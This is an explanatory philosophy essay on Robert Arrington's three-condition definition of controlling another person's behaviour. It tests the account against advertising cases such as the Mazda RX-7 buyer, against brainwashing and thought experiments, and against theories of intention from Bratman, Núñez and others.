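# Defining manipulation by the controller's intentions: the three-condition account, subliminal influence and teaching

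## What does it mean to control or manipulate someone?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people think, want or do. Philosophers usually contrast it with both rational persuasion and coercion, but agree on little else. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) dates the first recorded English use of the word in this psychological sense to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning only to the 1970s.

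One way to define manipulation, or the closely related idea of control, is by the intentions of the person doing it. Robert Arrington took this approach in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), setting out three conditions under which one person controls another's behaviour. He argued from them that advertisers mostly influence consumers without controlling them. Roger Crisp published a reply in 1987. Arrington's account is short and precise enough to test. Two of the hardest tests are subliminal messages, which seem to be a clear case of control, and teaching, which does not seem to be control.

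### The basic terms

Influence is broader than control or manipulation. It covers anything one person does that changes another's beliefs, desires, feelings or actions. For example, smiling at a clerk to get better service is influence, and few people would object to it.

Rational persuasion works by offering reasons the target can assess. Patrick Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, imagines a charity worker who asks a woman called Valerie for a donation and points out her moral reasons to help people in need. Coercion works by threat, as when a robber tells Valerie "your money or your life". Both men want her to hand over money, and neither hides how he is trying to get it. Deception works by making someone believe something false. A man at a fork in the road deceives drivers bound for Pinsk if he sends them to Minsk, perhaps because he earns a dollar for every car that arrives there.

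Manipulation covers a varied set of tactics. In the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a man called Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and still wants her to change her plans. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, get her to doubt her own judgment, or let her know that he will sulk if she refuses.

To control someone's behaviour is to bring it about on purpose and leave little to chance. A parent controls what her son does one evening when she confiscates his phone, turns off the television and sits at the table until he finishes his homework. The usual complaint against manipulators is that they undermine autonomy. A person is autonomous when she governs her own desires, choices and actions, as someone does when she gives up smoking because she has decided to.

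Not all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation. A man who wears cologne on a date hopes to attract his companion without giving her any reasons, but few people would call him a manipulator.

Not every lie counts as manipulation, either. The philosopher Joel Rudinow, who came up with the Pinsk case, thought that the man at the fork doesn't manipulate the drivers because he exploits their existing goal without changing it. In Todd's version, the man tells the drivers that a horrible accident has closed the road to Pinsk, so they decide to go to Minsk instead. This lie changes their goal, but they would still probably complain that he duped them, not that he manipulated them. Todd suspects that manipulation requires some special knowledge of the target's situation or psychology, beyond the general fact that people trust what strangers tell them. He adds that marketers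 typically work with general facts about groups, which may be why someone can find an advertisement objectionable without finding it manipulative.

### The quarrel over advertising

Arrington joined an argument about advertising that Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) had popularised twenty-five years earlier. Packard's opening paragraph, reproduced in the web essay *Vance Packard and The Hidden Persuaders*, describes large-scale efforts to steer people's habits and purchases with insights from psychiatry and the social sciences, typically beneath their awareness. The trade called this motivational research. Agencies looked for hidden needs and built advertisements around them. They could sell window air conditioners to people who felt unsafe at night, because the machine drowns out small noises and provides a sort of company. They glamorised the "creative" housewife to sell cake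 mix, on the theory that baking a cake symbolises giving birth.

Some of Packard's most striking evidence came from people in advertising, including two quotations that Arrington repeats. In 1941 the consultant Ernest Dichter told agencies that they were "one of the most advanced laboratories in psychology", and a year later an advertising man wrote that psychology held promise for "controlling" people's behaviour. A consultant has good reason to boast about his power over the public, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Packard wasn't wholly hostile to advertising. He calls it "a colorful, diverting aspect of American life" in a passage that Digital History's *Advertisements* reproduces.

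The behaviourist B. F. Skinner made a more sweeping claim. In Rogers and Skinner's *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (1956), a symposium in *Science*, he asked why anyone buys a particular car. Perhaps the manufacturer sponsors our favourite programme, or we have seen beautiful people driving the car in glamorous places, or the ornament on the bonnet is a phallic symbol. He thought our concept of freedom makes little or no provision for recognising these kinds of control. Skinner used the word "control" broadly, writing in the same paper that science is increasing our power to "influence, change, mold—in a word, control—human behavior" (the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021, quotes the line from *Cumulative Record*). If influence and control are the same thing, then advertisers trivially control their customers, as does anyone who affects anyone else, so Arrington needed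 a narrower notion.

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the standard defence of ever-growing production, that it satisfies people's wants. He argued that this defence works only if the wants are urgent, and that they can be urgent only if they originate with the person who has them. But in a rich society, he claimed, production itself creates much of what people want. This happens passively when people copy their neighbours, and actively when producers advertise, since the "central function" of advertising is "to create desires".

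Galbraith asks the reader to picture a man whom demons attack each morning with a craving for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons come on their own, we should applaud the effort to find him the goods. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying the cravings only stirs them up, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith thinks such wants must be weak if they need advertising, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

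In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek (1961) accepted the premise but denied that the conclusion followed. He thought that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. No one would want novels if nobody wrote any, and schools try to give children a taste for literature that they wouldn't otherwise have. If every want created by its supplier counted for little, literature would be worthless.

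Hayek also noticed an ambiguity in Galbraith's claim that wants "depend on" production, which suggests that producers determine wants without quite claiming it. Each producer would like to determine what consumers want, but he is competing with all the others, and the consumer still chooses among their offers. Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what people want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity.

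The point about competition applies better to a single firm than to advertising as a whole. In an extract from *The New Industrial State* that Digital History also prints, Galbraith suggests that without massive persuasion people in a rich society might well have become less interested in acquiring more goods. Competition between two car makers does little to answer this, because both encourage people to want a car.

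Arrington takes from Hayek the lesson that a desire can come from the surrounding culture, including television commercials, and still be one's own. This slightly changes Hayek's claim. Hayek admits that his taste for Jane Austen is not "original with myself", and denies that this makes it unimportant. Arrington wants to say that such desires are "truly mine", so he needs a test of ownership that doesn't depend on where a desire came from.

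### Arrington's four questions

Critics said that advertisers violate consumers' autonomy, while defenders said that advertisers give people information, or simply what they want. Theodore Levitt of the Harvard Business School went further and defended puffery, which is making exaggerated or fanciful claims about a product, such as Revlon's promise that a colour for lips and nails would be an "adventure in paradise". Levitt argued that people buy cosmetics for hope and adventure, and that advertisers take the same liberties with reality as artists and priests.

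Arrington thought autonomy was too complex to address directly, so he broke the issue into four questions. Are the desires behind a purchase autonomous? Are the desire and the choice rational? Is the choice free? Does the advertiser control or manipulate the buyer? He set aside the question of whether advertisements deceive people.

Arrington's account of autonomous desire borrows from Harry Frankfurt's work on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A kleptomaniac wants to steal but also wants to be rid of that desire, so it isn't truly his. If a man sees a hair dye commercial and is content with his sudden wish to look young, however, his desire is autonomous. Arrington concludes that consumers fully accept most of the desires that advertising induces in them, and that cases like his own unwelcome desire for a steak sauce are exceptional.

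For Arrington, a rational desire or choice is one based on relevant information, and a person's existing desires determine which information is relevant. Someone who buys a shirt to feel fashionable learns something useful from seeing it advertised everywhere, since that suggests other people keep buying it. So advertising may lead people into irrational choices, but he thinks it probably doesn't most of the time.

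On Arrington's account, a person acts freely if he acts for a reason, or if he would have acted otherwise had he been aware of a good reason to. Someone who buys a new Mazda knowing that it will leave his family dangerously short of food acts compulsively. Arrington concludes that some Mazda buyers act compulsively and others don't.

He answers the fourth question using his three conditions. C controls P when C intends P to do some act A, C's intention is causally effective in bringing A about, and C intends to ensure that all the necessary conditions of A hold. He says advertisers influence people without controlling them, because they appeal to desires for youth or adventure that people already have.

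Crisp answered Arrington on all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Crisp's paper among the influential arguments that non-informational advertising can be manipulative. On Arrington's side it lists Michael Phillips, who in 1997 gathered a large body of empirical evidence that critics vastly overestimate the power of advertising. Such evidence matters because Arrington's conclusions are nearly all about how often something happens, and much of his support for them is his own experience as a shopper, such as often going back for the same product without regret.

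### Where control and manipulation come apart

Arrington puts his three conditions under the heading "Control or Manipulation" and asks when "these activities" occur. He then defines "controls the behavior of" but gives no separate definition of manipulation. He seems to assume that one analysis covers both.

Someone can control a person without manipulating them. The robber intends Valerie to hand over her money, she does it because of his threat, and he has left her practically no alternative. On any ordinary understanding, he controls what she does. But he isn't manipulating her, because he has told her exactly what he wants and what will happen if she refuses.

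The opposite case, in which someone acts manipulatively without controlling anyone, is at least as common. Suppose Irving tries the guilt trip, but Tonya sees what he is doing and does what she had planned anyway. He hasn't controlled her. You could say that he only tried to manipulate her, but the attempt was still manipulative, and she can hold it against him. Control, as Arrington defines it, requires success, but much of what people dislike about manipulation is present in the attempt, whether or not it works.

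A manipulator may succeed without controlling the other person. If Tonya was already wavering and Irving's sulking tipped the balance, he manipulated her, though he could not have guaranteed the result. In the advertising dispute, Arrington's argument, if it works, establishes that advertisers rarely control consumers. They might still manipulate consumers on a large scale, which was at least half of Packard's complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Arrington as arguing that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, but a definition of control cannot establish that.

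In debates about free will, philosophers also use "manipulation" for imagined cases in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, by supernatural means, direct engineering of the brain or radical brainwashing. The encyclopedia entry calls this global manipulation, as opposed to the ordinary kind that Irving practises. Todd describes neuroscientists who have secretly put a chip in Jones's brain and can give him desires by remote control. They manipulate Jones much as an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine, and it would be odd to call them manipulative people for that. Philosophers use cases like this to ask whether anyone could be free or responsible if earlier causes fixed everything he did, but we don't need to answer that question to understand ordinary manipulation such as a guilt trip.

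But the chip raises a problem for one of Arrington's tests. Suppose the neuroscientists give Jones a desire to rob a shop, and also a desire to have that desire. By the standard that Arrington borrowed from Frankfurt, the desire to rob is now Jones's own. No advertiser has that kind of power, but the case suggests that how someone came to endorse a desire matters, as well as whether he endorses it. Arrington also describes a controller as someone who guarantees the outcome, which fits the neuroscientists far better than any advertiser. His own clearest example, the brainwasher, is similarly extreme.

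## What are the three conditions, and how should the third be read?

Arrington first proposed his definition of control in a 1980 talk, "Forms and Limits of Control", and repeated it in the advertising paper two years later. He writes C for the controller, P for the other person (the target) and A for the act that C wants from P. C controls P's behaviour if and only if:

1. C intends P to do A;
2. C's intention is causally effective in bringing A about;
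3. C also "intends to ensure that all of the necessary conditions of A are satisfied".

"If and only if" means that C controls P whenever all three conditions hold, and doesn't control P when any of them fails. A necessary condition of an act is something without which the act would not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which human life requires. The necessary conditions of a purchase usually include a desire, some beliefs about the product, the money to pay for it and somewhere to buy it.

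### What each condition is for

The first condition rules out accidental influence. Suppose a man parks a new sports car in his drive, and his envious neighbour buys the same model. The man caused the purchase but didn't mean to, so he didn't control his neighbour. Arrington calls control "the intentional production of behavior". This already excludes much of what Skinner called control, since a person's surroundings and history of rewards have no intentions.

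The second condition, as Arrington explains it, is that the intention must give rise to the conditions that bring the act about. A mother may intend her daughter to study medicine and take steps towards it, but if the daughter never notices those steps and applies because she admires her biology teacher, the mother's intention doesn't meet this condition.

This still lets in some flukes. Suppose a car salesman is so intent on a sale that his hands shake and he spills coffee on his shirt, and the customer buys the car out of pity. The salesman's intention led to the purchase, but not in any way he planned. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and Arrington doesn't say how his definition would exclude it.

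Without a third condition, the definition would cover too much. When a woman at dinner asks the man beside her to pass the salt, she intends him to pass it, and he does so because she asked, but she doesn't control him. Arrington distinguishes control from "just having input" into what someone does. A referee who writes a glowing letter for a job candidate has input, and her letter may even make the difference, but she leaves the decision to the committee. A controller, by contrast, is "as it were guaranteeing" the result.

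### Two wordings and three readings

Arrington's definition mentions "all of the necessary conditions" of the act, but when he explains it, he requires only that the controller intend to establish "any otherwise unsatisfied necessary conditions". The controller apparently need not intend to establish conditions that already hold.

When he then gives his verdict on advertisers, he uses a stronger verb, denying that the advertiser "intends to produce all of the necessary conditions for our purchases". Producing a condition is more than ensuring that it holds. If the back door is already shut, you can ensure that it is shut by checking it, without having shut it yourself.

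These wordings allow at least three readings. Arrington doesn't distinguish them, and the names are not his.

- On the strict reading, C must intend to produce every necessary condition of A himself.
- On the remaining-conditions reading, C must intend to supply only those necessary conditions that are not already met.
- On the any-contingency reading, C must be set on supplying whatever condition might turn out to be missing, including P's basic desires.

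The phrase "any otherwise unsatisfied" fits both the remaining-conditions reading and the any-contingency reading. Suppose a woman says she will pay any outstanding bills on her late father's house. She may know that there is only a gas bill and plan to pay that, or she may have resolved to pay whatever turns up, however large. On the remaining-conditions reading, a controller needs only a plan like the one to pay the gas bill, while the any-contingency reading requires the open-ended resolve. Arrington's talk of guaranteeing suggests the resolve, because someone who would give up when a second bill arrived hasn't guaranteed that all the bills will be paid.

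### The man who buys a Mazda

Arrington's main example is the Mazda RX-7, a sports car. Take a buyer called Leo, who has some savings and has wanted for years to feel young and powerful. He sees a commercial that makes the RX-7 look like the way to feel that, and he buys one from the dealer in his town. Without the commercial he wouldn't have bought it.

| Necessary condition of Leo's purchase | Who supplies it |
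|---|---|
| A basic desire, for youth or power | Leo, who had it before the commercial |
| A belief or association linking the RX-7 with youth or power | The advertiser |
| A desire for an RX-7 in particular | The advertiser, working on the desire Leo already had |
| The money | Leo |
| A dealer with an RX-7 to sell | The manufacturer and the dealer, before the commercial |

Someone else might buy an RX-7 with no interest in youth or power, perhaps because he needs a car and likes the colour. But these conditions are necessary for Leo's purchase, in the sense that he wouldn't have bought the car if any had been missing.

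Arrington wonders whether a car company can intend a stranger to buy a car or can only hope that he will. If we assume for now that it can, the company's intention was also effective, since it led to the commercial, which led to the sale. Whether the company controlled Leo then depends on the third condition.

On the strict reading, it didn't, because the company never intended to give Leo his savings or his desire for power. This matches Arrington's own reason for acquitting advertisers, which is that they appeal to desires people already have.

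On the remaining-conditions reading, the company did control Leo. He already had the desire to feel a certain way, the money and a dealer to buy from. He lacked only the link between the car and that feeling, and the desire for the car that followed from it. The company set out to supply both. Arrington's defence of the company therefore fails for the customers a car company most wants to reach, those who already have the desire and the money.

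It doesn't fail for every viewer. Arrington says he has the urge to own an RX-7 but can't afford one. An affordable price is the condition missing in his case, and the company has no plan to give him the money. If it offered him a loan he could manage, it would be supplying that condition too.

On the any-contingency reading, whether the company controlled Leo depends on what it would have done if he had never cared about youth or power. Presumably it would have done nothing and sold the car to someone else. Arrington says the advertiser offers symbols meant to work "only if the potential purchaser has certain desires". So on this reading, the company still didn't control Leo.

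Arrington could keep the remaining-conditions reading and still acquit the company by counting Leo's decision as a further necessary condition, since the company leaves that decision to Leo. Leo might have the desire, the money and a dealer nearby, see the commercial, and still decide that he would rather have a boat.

This defence is reasonable, but it differs from Arrington's because it depends on how reliably commercials turn people like Leo into buyers, not on his basic desires. If one such viewer in a thousand buys the car, the company is relying on chance, but if nearly all of them do, it is hard to say that the company left the decision open. On this defence, Michael Phillips's evidence that critics overestimate the power of advertising would help Arrington more than his own point about desires does.

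Without that addition, the remaining-conditions reading covers far too many cases. The man at dinner was willing to help, had a free hand and could reach the salt. He lacked only the knowledge that the woman wanted it, and she supplied that, so on this reading she controlled him.

Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, starts from a similarly ordinary case. He reads about a clothes sale, goes to the shop and buys a jacket because he likes its colour, style and material. He regards this as plainly autonomous. But if the shop intended him to come and buy, and he lacked only news of the sale, the remaining-conditions reading implies that the shop controlled him.

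This matters because people often treat control as an excuse. Vaidya, in *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, imagines buying a hair product that he knows may pollute the environment. He shares responsibility for the pollution if he chose the product freely, but arguably not if the advertiser manipulated him into buying it. If a definition counted every shopper who responds to a sale notice as controlled by the shop, nearly everyone would have this excuse.

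The underlying problem with the remaining-conditions reading is that the third condition then excludes very few cases. When P acts because of C's intention, C has usually supplied the last thing that was missing. The third condition would still exclude a case where C leaves some other gap for luck or a third person to fill, for example. But it would no longer separate control from ordinary successful influence, which is what Arrington added it to do.

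### Why nobody could meet the strict reading

The strict reading has the opposite fault of excluding almost every case of control, because nobody supplies every precondition of another person's act. A car company, for example, doesn't supply the air its customers breathe or the language in which they read the contract, and there would be no sale without these.

That includes the brainwasher, Arrington's model of a controller. Arrington says that the brainwasher "arranges all of the necessary conditions for belief", unlike a liberal teacher, who only seeks to influence her students. But suppose a captor wants his prisoner to believe that the prisoner's country has betrayed him. He keeps the prisoner alone, deprives him of sleep, repeats the same story every day and gives him extra food when he agrees with it. The captor produces the isolation, the exhaustion and the repetition, but the method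 also depends on the prisoner's hunger, his fear, his wish for company and his ability to understand what he hears, none of which the captor produces.

On the strict reading, the captor doesn't control his prisoner and the Mazda company doesn't control Leo, because both rely on desires their targets already had. On the remaining-conditions reading, both are controllers. Arrington wants to count the captor as a controller and the company as a mere influence, but neither reading gives that result.

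Arrington might reply that air, language and hunger are only background conditions, and that the controller need only supply the real causes. Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists as an open question how causes differ from mere background conditions, "if at all". Even a good way of distinguishing them might not help Arrington. Leo had wanted power for years before he saw the commercial, just as the prisoner had feared pain for years before his capture. If the prisoner's fear is part of the background, it is hard to see why Leo's desire isn't.

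Crisp criticised the same weakness with a thought experiment. An Evil Genius has put electrodes in Crisp's brain and wants him to dance a jig. The plan works only because Crisp already has an unconscious desire for power. The electrodes link dancing with the fulfilment of that desire and scramble his reasoning so that he thinks he is dancing because he likes to dance. The Evil Genius didn't supply the desire for power, so by Arrington's reasoning he doesn't control Crisp. Crisp finds this highly counter-intuitive, and thinks persuasive advertising scrambles consumers' reasoning in a similar way.

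Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, sides with Crisp. A Coca-Cola advertisement doesn't make anyone thirsty, so it doesn't ensure every necessary condition of a purchase, but Aylsworth thinks that requiring it to do so is "too high of a bar for manipulation".

Both critics take Arrington to require that the controller produce all the conditions. That is fair, since he says so in his verdict on advertisers. But their objection doesn't apply to the remaining-conditions reading, on which the Evil Genius plainly controls Crisp. Arrington could avoid the objection by adopting that reading, but he would then have to admit that the Mazda company controls Leo.

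### Does the any-contingency reading rescue the account?

The any-contingency reading looks like Arrington's best chance, because it can distinguish the captor from the car company. If hunger doesn't work on the prisoner, the captor will try fear, then kindness or drugs. He has the prisoner for as long as he needs and won't stop until the prisoner adopts the belief. A company that fails to interest one viewer moves on to the next.

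The contrast depends on the captor's persistence, but some people use his methods without persisting. Imagine a cult recruiter who looks for lonely people. He cuts them off from their families and repeats the cult's doctrine to them day and night, but he drops anyone who turns out to have enough friends, because he has no plan for making them lonely. On the any-contingency reading, he therefore doesn't control even the people he recruits. Like an advertiser who buys time during programmes that likely customers watch, he chooses people who already have the right desire, which saves him the trouble of creating it.

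Valerie's robber relies on her wish to stay alive. If she hadn't cared about living, he couldn't have given her that wish, and he would have left empty-handed or shot her. So the any-contingency reading implies, implausibly, that he doesn't control her when she hands over the money.

The Evil Genius raises a different difficulty for the any-contingency reading. Crisp doesn't mention what the Evil Genius would have done with a victim who had no desire for power. He might have implanted one, or he might have given up and found another victim. On the any-contingency reading, he controls Crisp if he would have implanted the desire, but not if he would have given up. But Crisp dances the same jig, because of the same electrodes, in either case, so it is strange for his being under control to depend on a back-up plan the Evil Genius never used.

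The same applies to advertisers. Suppose two companies show Leo identical commercials with identical results, but one also has a deluded plan, which it never has to use, to create a desire for power in anyone who lacks it and to pay for the car of anyone who is short of money. Under Arrington's third condition, only that company would control Leo, because the condition depends on what the controller intends. A deluded company can therefore count as controlling its customers when a more modest one with exactly the same effect on them does not.

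One could soften the any-contingency reading so that C need only be ready for things that are reasonably likely to go wrong. This helps with the robber, since very few people are indifferent to being shot. It also keeps the verdict on the Mazda company, because many viewers have no money for a sports car or no interest in feeling powerful. But people at dinner almost always pass the salt, so the woman who asks for it has no likely setback to prepare for, and the softened version would again make her a controller.

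Crisp himself thinks that one person controls another by causing the other to act for reasons he could not accept as good or justifiable. He suggests that we therefore stop asking who supplied which conditions. On this view, the prisoner is under control because he couldn't go on holding his new belief if he accepted how he acquired it. It doesn't matter whether the captor also gave him his fear of pain.

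### The concession about moulding tastes

In a note at the end of his paper, Arrington admits that advertisers would sometimes be controllers. He is answering Alex Michalos, who had distinguished between appealing to people's tastes and moulding them, and implied that advertisers do both. Arrington replies that it depends on what "tastes" means. If it means basic desires and wants, he agrees that advertisers control their customers to the extent that they intentionally mould those desires. If moulding a taste only means creating a desire for a particular product, the advertiser may well be appealing to something more basic, and then it isn't control. He adds that he doesn't see what evidence Michalos has for the claim.

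This concession is hard to reconcile with the strict reading. A company that gave Leo his desire for power would still have left him to find the money, so it would not have produced every necessary condition of the purchase. Arrington seems to care less about necessary conditions in general than about the basic desires that move people to act. But producing those desires can't be the whole test of control either, because the robber and the captor both work on basic desires that they did nothing to create.

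It is also unclear which desires count as basic. Leo wants an RX-7 because he wants to feel powerful, and he may want that because he wants other people's respect. If a commercial gave him the desire to feel powerful, Arrington could still say that it appealed to his more basic desire for respect. As long as there is some deeper desire behind the new one, an advertiser can claim to have appealed to an existing taste. The concession would then apply only to a desire that an advertiser created without appealing to any existing one, and it is doubtful that anyone has ever done that.

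In discussing control, Arrington lists youth among the things people want before an advertiser reaches them. But in his hair dye example, the commercial gives him the wish to be young again, and he concedes that he may never have felt it before. If the desire for youth is basic, and the hair dye company meant to give it to him, then by the standard in his note the company controlled him.

Arrington could accept that result, since his two tests measure different things. Whether a desire is autonomous depends on whether the person endorses it, while control depends on what the controller intended and brought about. An advertiser could therefore control a man by giving him a desire that he is happy to have. Arrington never draws this conclusion, and it is awkward for him because he treats control as one way advertising might violate a consumer's autonomy.

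The word "intentionally" may protect advertisers more than anything else in the note. Aylsworth describes Lippke's 1989 claim that advertising encourages an "uncritical acceptance of the consumer lifestyle as a whole". Such acceptance would be a clear example of a basic taste, and the claim resembles Galbraith's suggestion that without advertising, people in a rich society might lose interest in acquiring more goods. But each company wants to sell its own products, such as cars or lipstick. Together, companies might give the public a taste for buying things without any of them intending to, and on Arrington's definition none of them would then have controlled anybody.

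## Can one person intend what another will do?

Arrington's first condition is that C intends P to do A, but he doubts that advertisers meet it. He finds it more natural to say that Mazda hopes a certain number of people will buy the RX-7, which is different from intending them to. A woman who sends her first novel to a publisher intends to post the parcel, but she can only hope that the publisher will accept the book. If Mazda is in her position, it doesn't control any of its customers, however we read the third condition.

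He then considers a theory that would remove the doubt. Some philosophers hold that to intend something is only to want it to happen and believe that it will. Mazda wants a certain part of the public to buy the car, and market research may give it good reason to believe that they will. On this theory, Mazda intends them to buy it.

### Wanting, expecting and planning

As it stands, the theory counts too much as intention. Mazda may want petrol to be cheap next summer, and believe economists' forecasts that it will be, without intending it to be cheap. It isn't doing anything to affect the price, and couldn't. A defender could add the condition that people must expect their own efforts to bring about the result.

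The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that no combination of desires and beliefs amounts to an intention, because it leaves out planning. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he points out that he can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, while knowing that he can't do both. But if he intended to do both, he would be irrational, because his plans could not all succeed. People also often choose between two options they find equally attractive, and then arrange other things around their choice. Their desires didn't favour the option they chose, so the decision must have added something.

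Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, draws on Bratman and others to describe what someone with an intention is disposed to do. Such a person treats the goal as settled, checks their progress and adjusts to it, rules out other plans that would defeat the goal, and finds and takes the means to it. The novelist does none of this about the publisher's decision once she has posted her parcel. Mazda's sales staff may do all of it, so "hope" seems too weak a word for their attitude. They set a target, watch the monthly figures, reject a price rise that would put buyers off, and book more airtime when sales fall short.

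Philosophers disagree about whether intending something requires believing that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports Paul Grice's observation that it is odd to say "I intend to do A, but I might not do it". Núñez replies with the example of a chess player who sets out to beat a much stronger opponent. The player expects to lose, but winning would mean so much to him that it is worth trying, and he plans his whole game around winning. If someone insists that this isn't an intention, Núñez is willing to call it a "practical commitment" instead, since it guides the player in the same way. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, still defends the older view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs.

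### Three limits on what a person can intend

Even if intentions are plans, it may be impossible to intend what somebody else does. Núñez discusses three proposed restrictions from a list by Bratman, who does not endorse them all.

- The own-action condition: people can intend only their own actions.
- The control condition: people can intend only what they believe they can control.
- The settle condition: people can intend only what they believe their intending it settles.

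Ferrero, in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, quotes Annette Baier's statement of the own-action condition, that my intentions must concern "my own future actions". If this is true, nobody meets Arrington's first condition, not even the robber who wants Valerie's money. Ordinary grammar gives the condition some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I intend that p" easily becomes "I intend to bring about that p", while "I intend to go home" is hard to turn into an intention that something be the case. So a defender would say that the robber really intends to bring it about that Valerie hands over her money.

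Núñez answers with the example of a general who one morning orders his troops to march south the next day. The general is certain that they will obey, so by the afternoon he no longer intends to do anything to make them march. But he still intends that they march. He would say so if his lieutenant asked, and it would be irrational for him to plan to cut their provisions if he knew that this would stop them.

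Kirk Ludwig defends the own-action condition with the case of a host who intends that two guests, Bud and Pearl, sit together at his party. The host forgets to invite them, but they turn up anyway and happen to sit together. Ludwig says the host got what he wanted but didn't carry out his intention, because he did nothing towards it. Núñez thinks the reason is instead that the goal never affected the host's thinking. If he had left Sally off the guest list because she would have come between them, his intention would have guided him, even though he did nothing to Bud or Pearl.

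Arrington doesn't need to win this argument, because he could rewrite his first condition to require that C intend to bring it about that P does A, and the rest of the account would work as before.

The control condition allows C to intend another person's free act if C can predict it. In Núñez's sense, you control an outcome if, given what you expect of everything else, your intending it would help to bring it about. The woman who wants the salt can intend that the man beside her pass it, because she can be confident that he will freely do so if she asks. Núñez rejects even this condition, because the chess player intends to win without believing that he controls whether he does. He keeps only the weaker limit that you can't intend something, such as a sunny day, if you believe that nothing you do could affect its chances. This still allows a salesperson to intend a sale, since they can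 believe that their efforts make it more likely.

The settle condition is the most serious threat to the idea that one person can intend another's free act. David Velleman argues that an intention settles a question both in fact and in the person's mind, and that nobody can settle a question that isn't up to them. If it is up to P whether to do A, then it doesn't seem to be up to C. Núñez replies that an intention has to settle what to aim at, not what will happen. He gives the example of intending to have a beer with his friends on Friday. They may decide not to come, but he has settled on the plan, so he sends the invitations and avoids reminding one friend about a debt, because the reminder might keep that friend away.

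The robber's case supports Núñez. The robber knows that Valerie could refuse and risk the consequences. If that meant he couldn't intend her to hand over the money, Arrington's first condition would exclude one of the clearest cases of control.

### One buyer among a million

Suppose Mazda shows its commercial to a million people and expects 2% of them, or 20,000, to buy the car. Leo is one of the million. Does Mazda intend for Leo to buy it?

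On the theory that Arrington considers, Mazda doesn't intend Leo or any other particular viewer to buy, though it does intend 20,000 sales. It gives each viewer a one in fifty chance of buying, so it doesn't believe that any particular viewer will. Similarly, a host who asks his guests to see that somebody brings a pudding may not intend any particular guest to bring one.

If someone can intend an outcome without believing it will happen, Mazda might intend each sale, as the chess player intends to win. But suppose Mazda has only 30,000 cars. It then knows that a million people can't all buy one, so by Bratman's standard it can't rationally intend for each of them to do so.

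Bratman has an example with the same structure. He plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The games are difficult, and he knows they are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible, because it improves his chance of hitting one. He hits the first target through skill, and so, he thinks, intentionally. But he was trying equally hard for both, so if he had intended to hit that target, he must also have intended to hit the other. Having both intentions would have been irrational, since he knew he couldn't hit both. He concludes that he hit the target intentionally without having intended to hit it.

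By the same reasoning, Mazda might intentionally bring about Leo's purchase without having intended that Leo buy. Mazda had only a one in fifty chance with Leo, so its success may have depended more on luck than the success in Bratman's example. But if Bratman is right, someone can intentionally produce a behaviour without intending that behaviour. This is awkward for Arrington, who describes control as the intentional production of behaviour and then requires C to intend that behaviour.

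Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's approach multiplies states that are nearly intentions. One alternative is that the player does intend to hit each target, and that it sometimes makes sense to have inconsistent intentions. On this view, Mazda could intend a million sales even with only 30,000 cars in stock.

Arrington raises a further question but doesn't answer it. If Mazda intends that a certain segment buy the car, and he belongs to that segment, does Mazda intend that he buy it? Or, he asks, "is control referentially opaque?"

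A sentence is referentially opaque if replacing one description of a person with another of the same person can turn it from true to false. Suppose Leo is the man who scratched the dealer's own car last week, but the dealer doesn't know this. If the dealer shakes hands with Leo, he shakes hands with the man who scratched his car. But he can intend to give Leo a discount without intending to give one to the man who scratched his car. Sentences about intending are therefore opaque, unlike sentences about shaking hands. So Mazda's intention about the segment doesn't imply that it has any intention about Leo.

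Control seems to be more like shaking hands. If the robber waits by a cash machine for whoever comes next, and Valerie comes, he controls her even though he has never heard of her. Arrington could allow for this by requiring only that C intend the act under some description that fits P, such as "the next person at the machine".

That would cover too many cases unless he limited the descriptions. "The people who will buy the car" fits Leo, and Mazda trivially intends that those people buy it. But the robber can pick out his victim before she does anything, while Mazda can't tell which viewers are its 20,000 buyers until they have bought. If C must be able to identify P in advance, a commercial with a 2% response fails the first condition. Arrington could then defend mass advertising without relying on the third condition. But this defence wouldn't protect a dealer who writes to fifty men who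 have test-driven the RX-7 and expects forty-five of them to buy.

### When the plan works by accident

The second condition, that C's intention is causally effective, is also hard to apply to large audiences. Suppose that 5,000 of Mazda's 20,000 buyers would have bought the car without seeing the commercial. The commercial then produced the other 15,000 sales, but there may be no way to tell which sales those were.

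A harder problem is the deviant causal chain, like the one that led from the salesman's spilled coffee to his sale. Suppose a father is determined that his daughter will sell her motorcycle. He plans to frighten her with accident statistics and has resolved to do whatever else it takes. He prints the statistics at work and leaves a copy in the printer, where a colleague who collects old motorcycles finds it. The colleague asks about the daughter's motorcycle and offers her a good price. She accepts without ever having seen the statistics.

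All three of Arrington's conditions seem to hold. The father intended the sale, his intention led to it, and he meant to ensure that everything needed for the sale was in place. But his daughter simply took a good offer from someone else, and it would be strange to say that her father controlled her.

In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) adapts a principle from Carolina Sartorio, on which someone who is responsible for an action is also responsible for its outcome if she intended and foresaw that the action would cause the outcome in roughly the way it did. A similar clause would help Arrington, who could require that C's intention bring A about in roughly the way C intended and foresaw, which the father's intention did not do.

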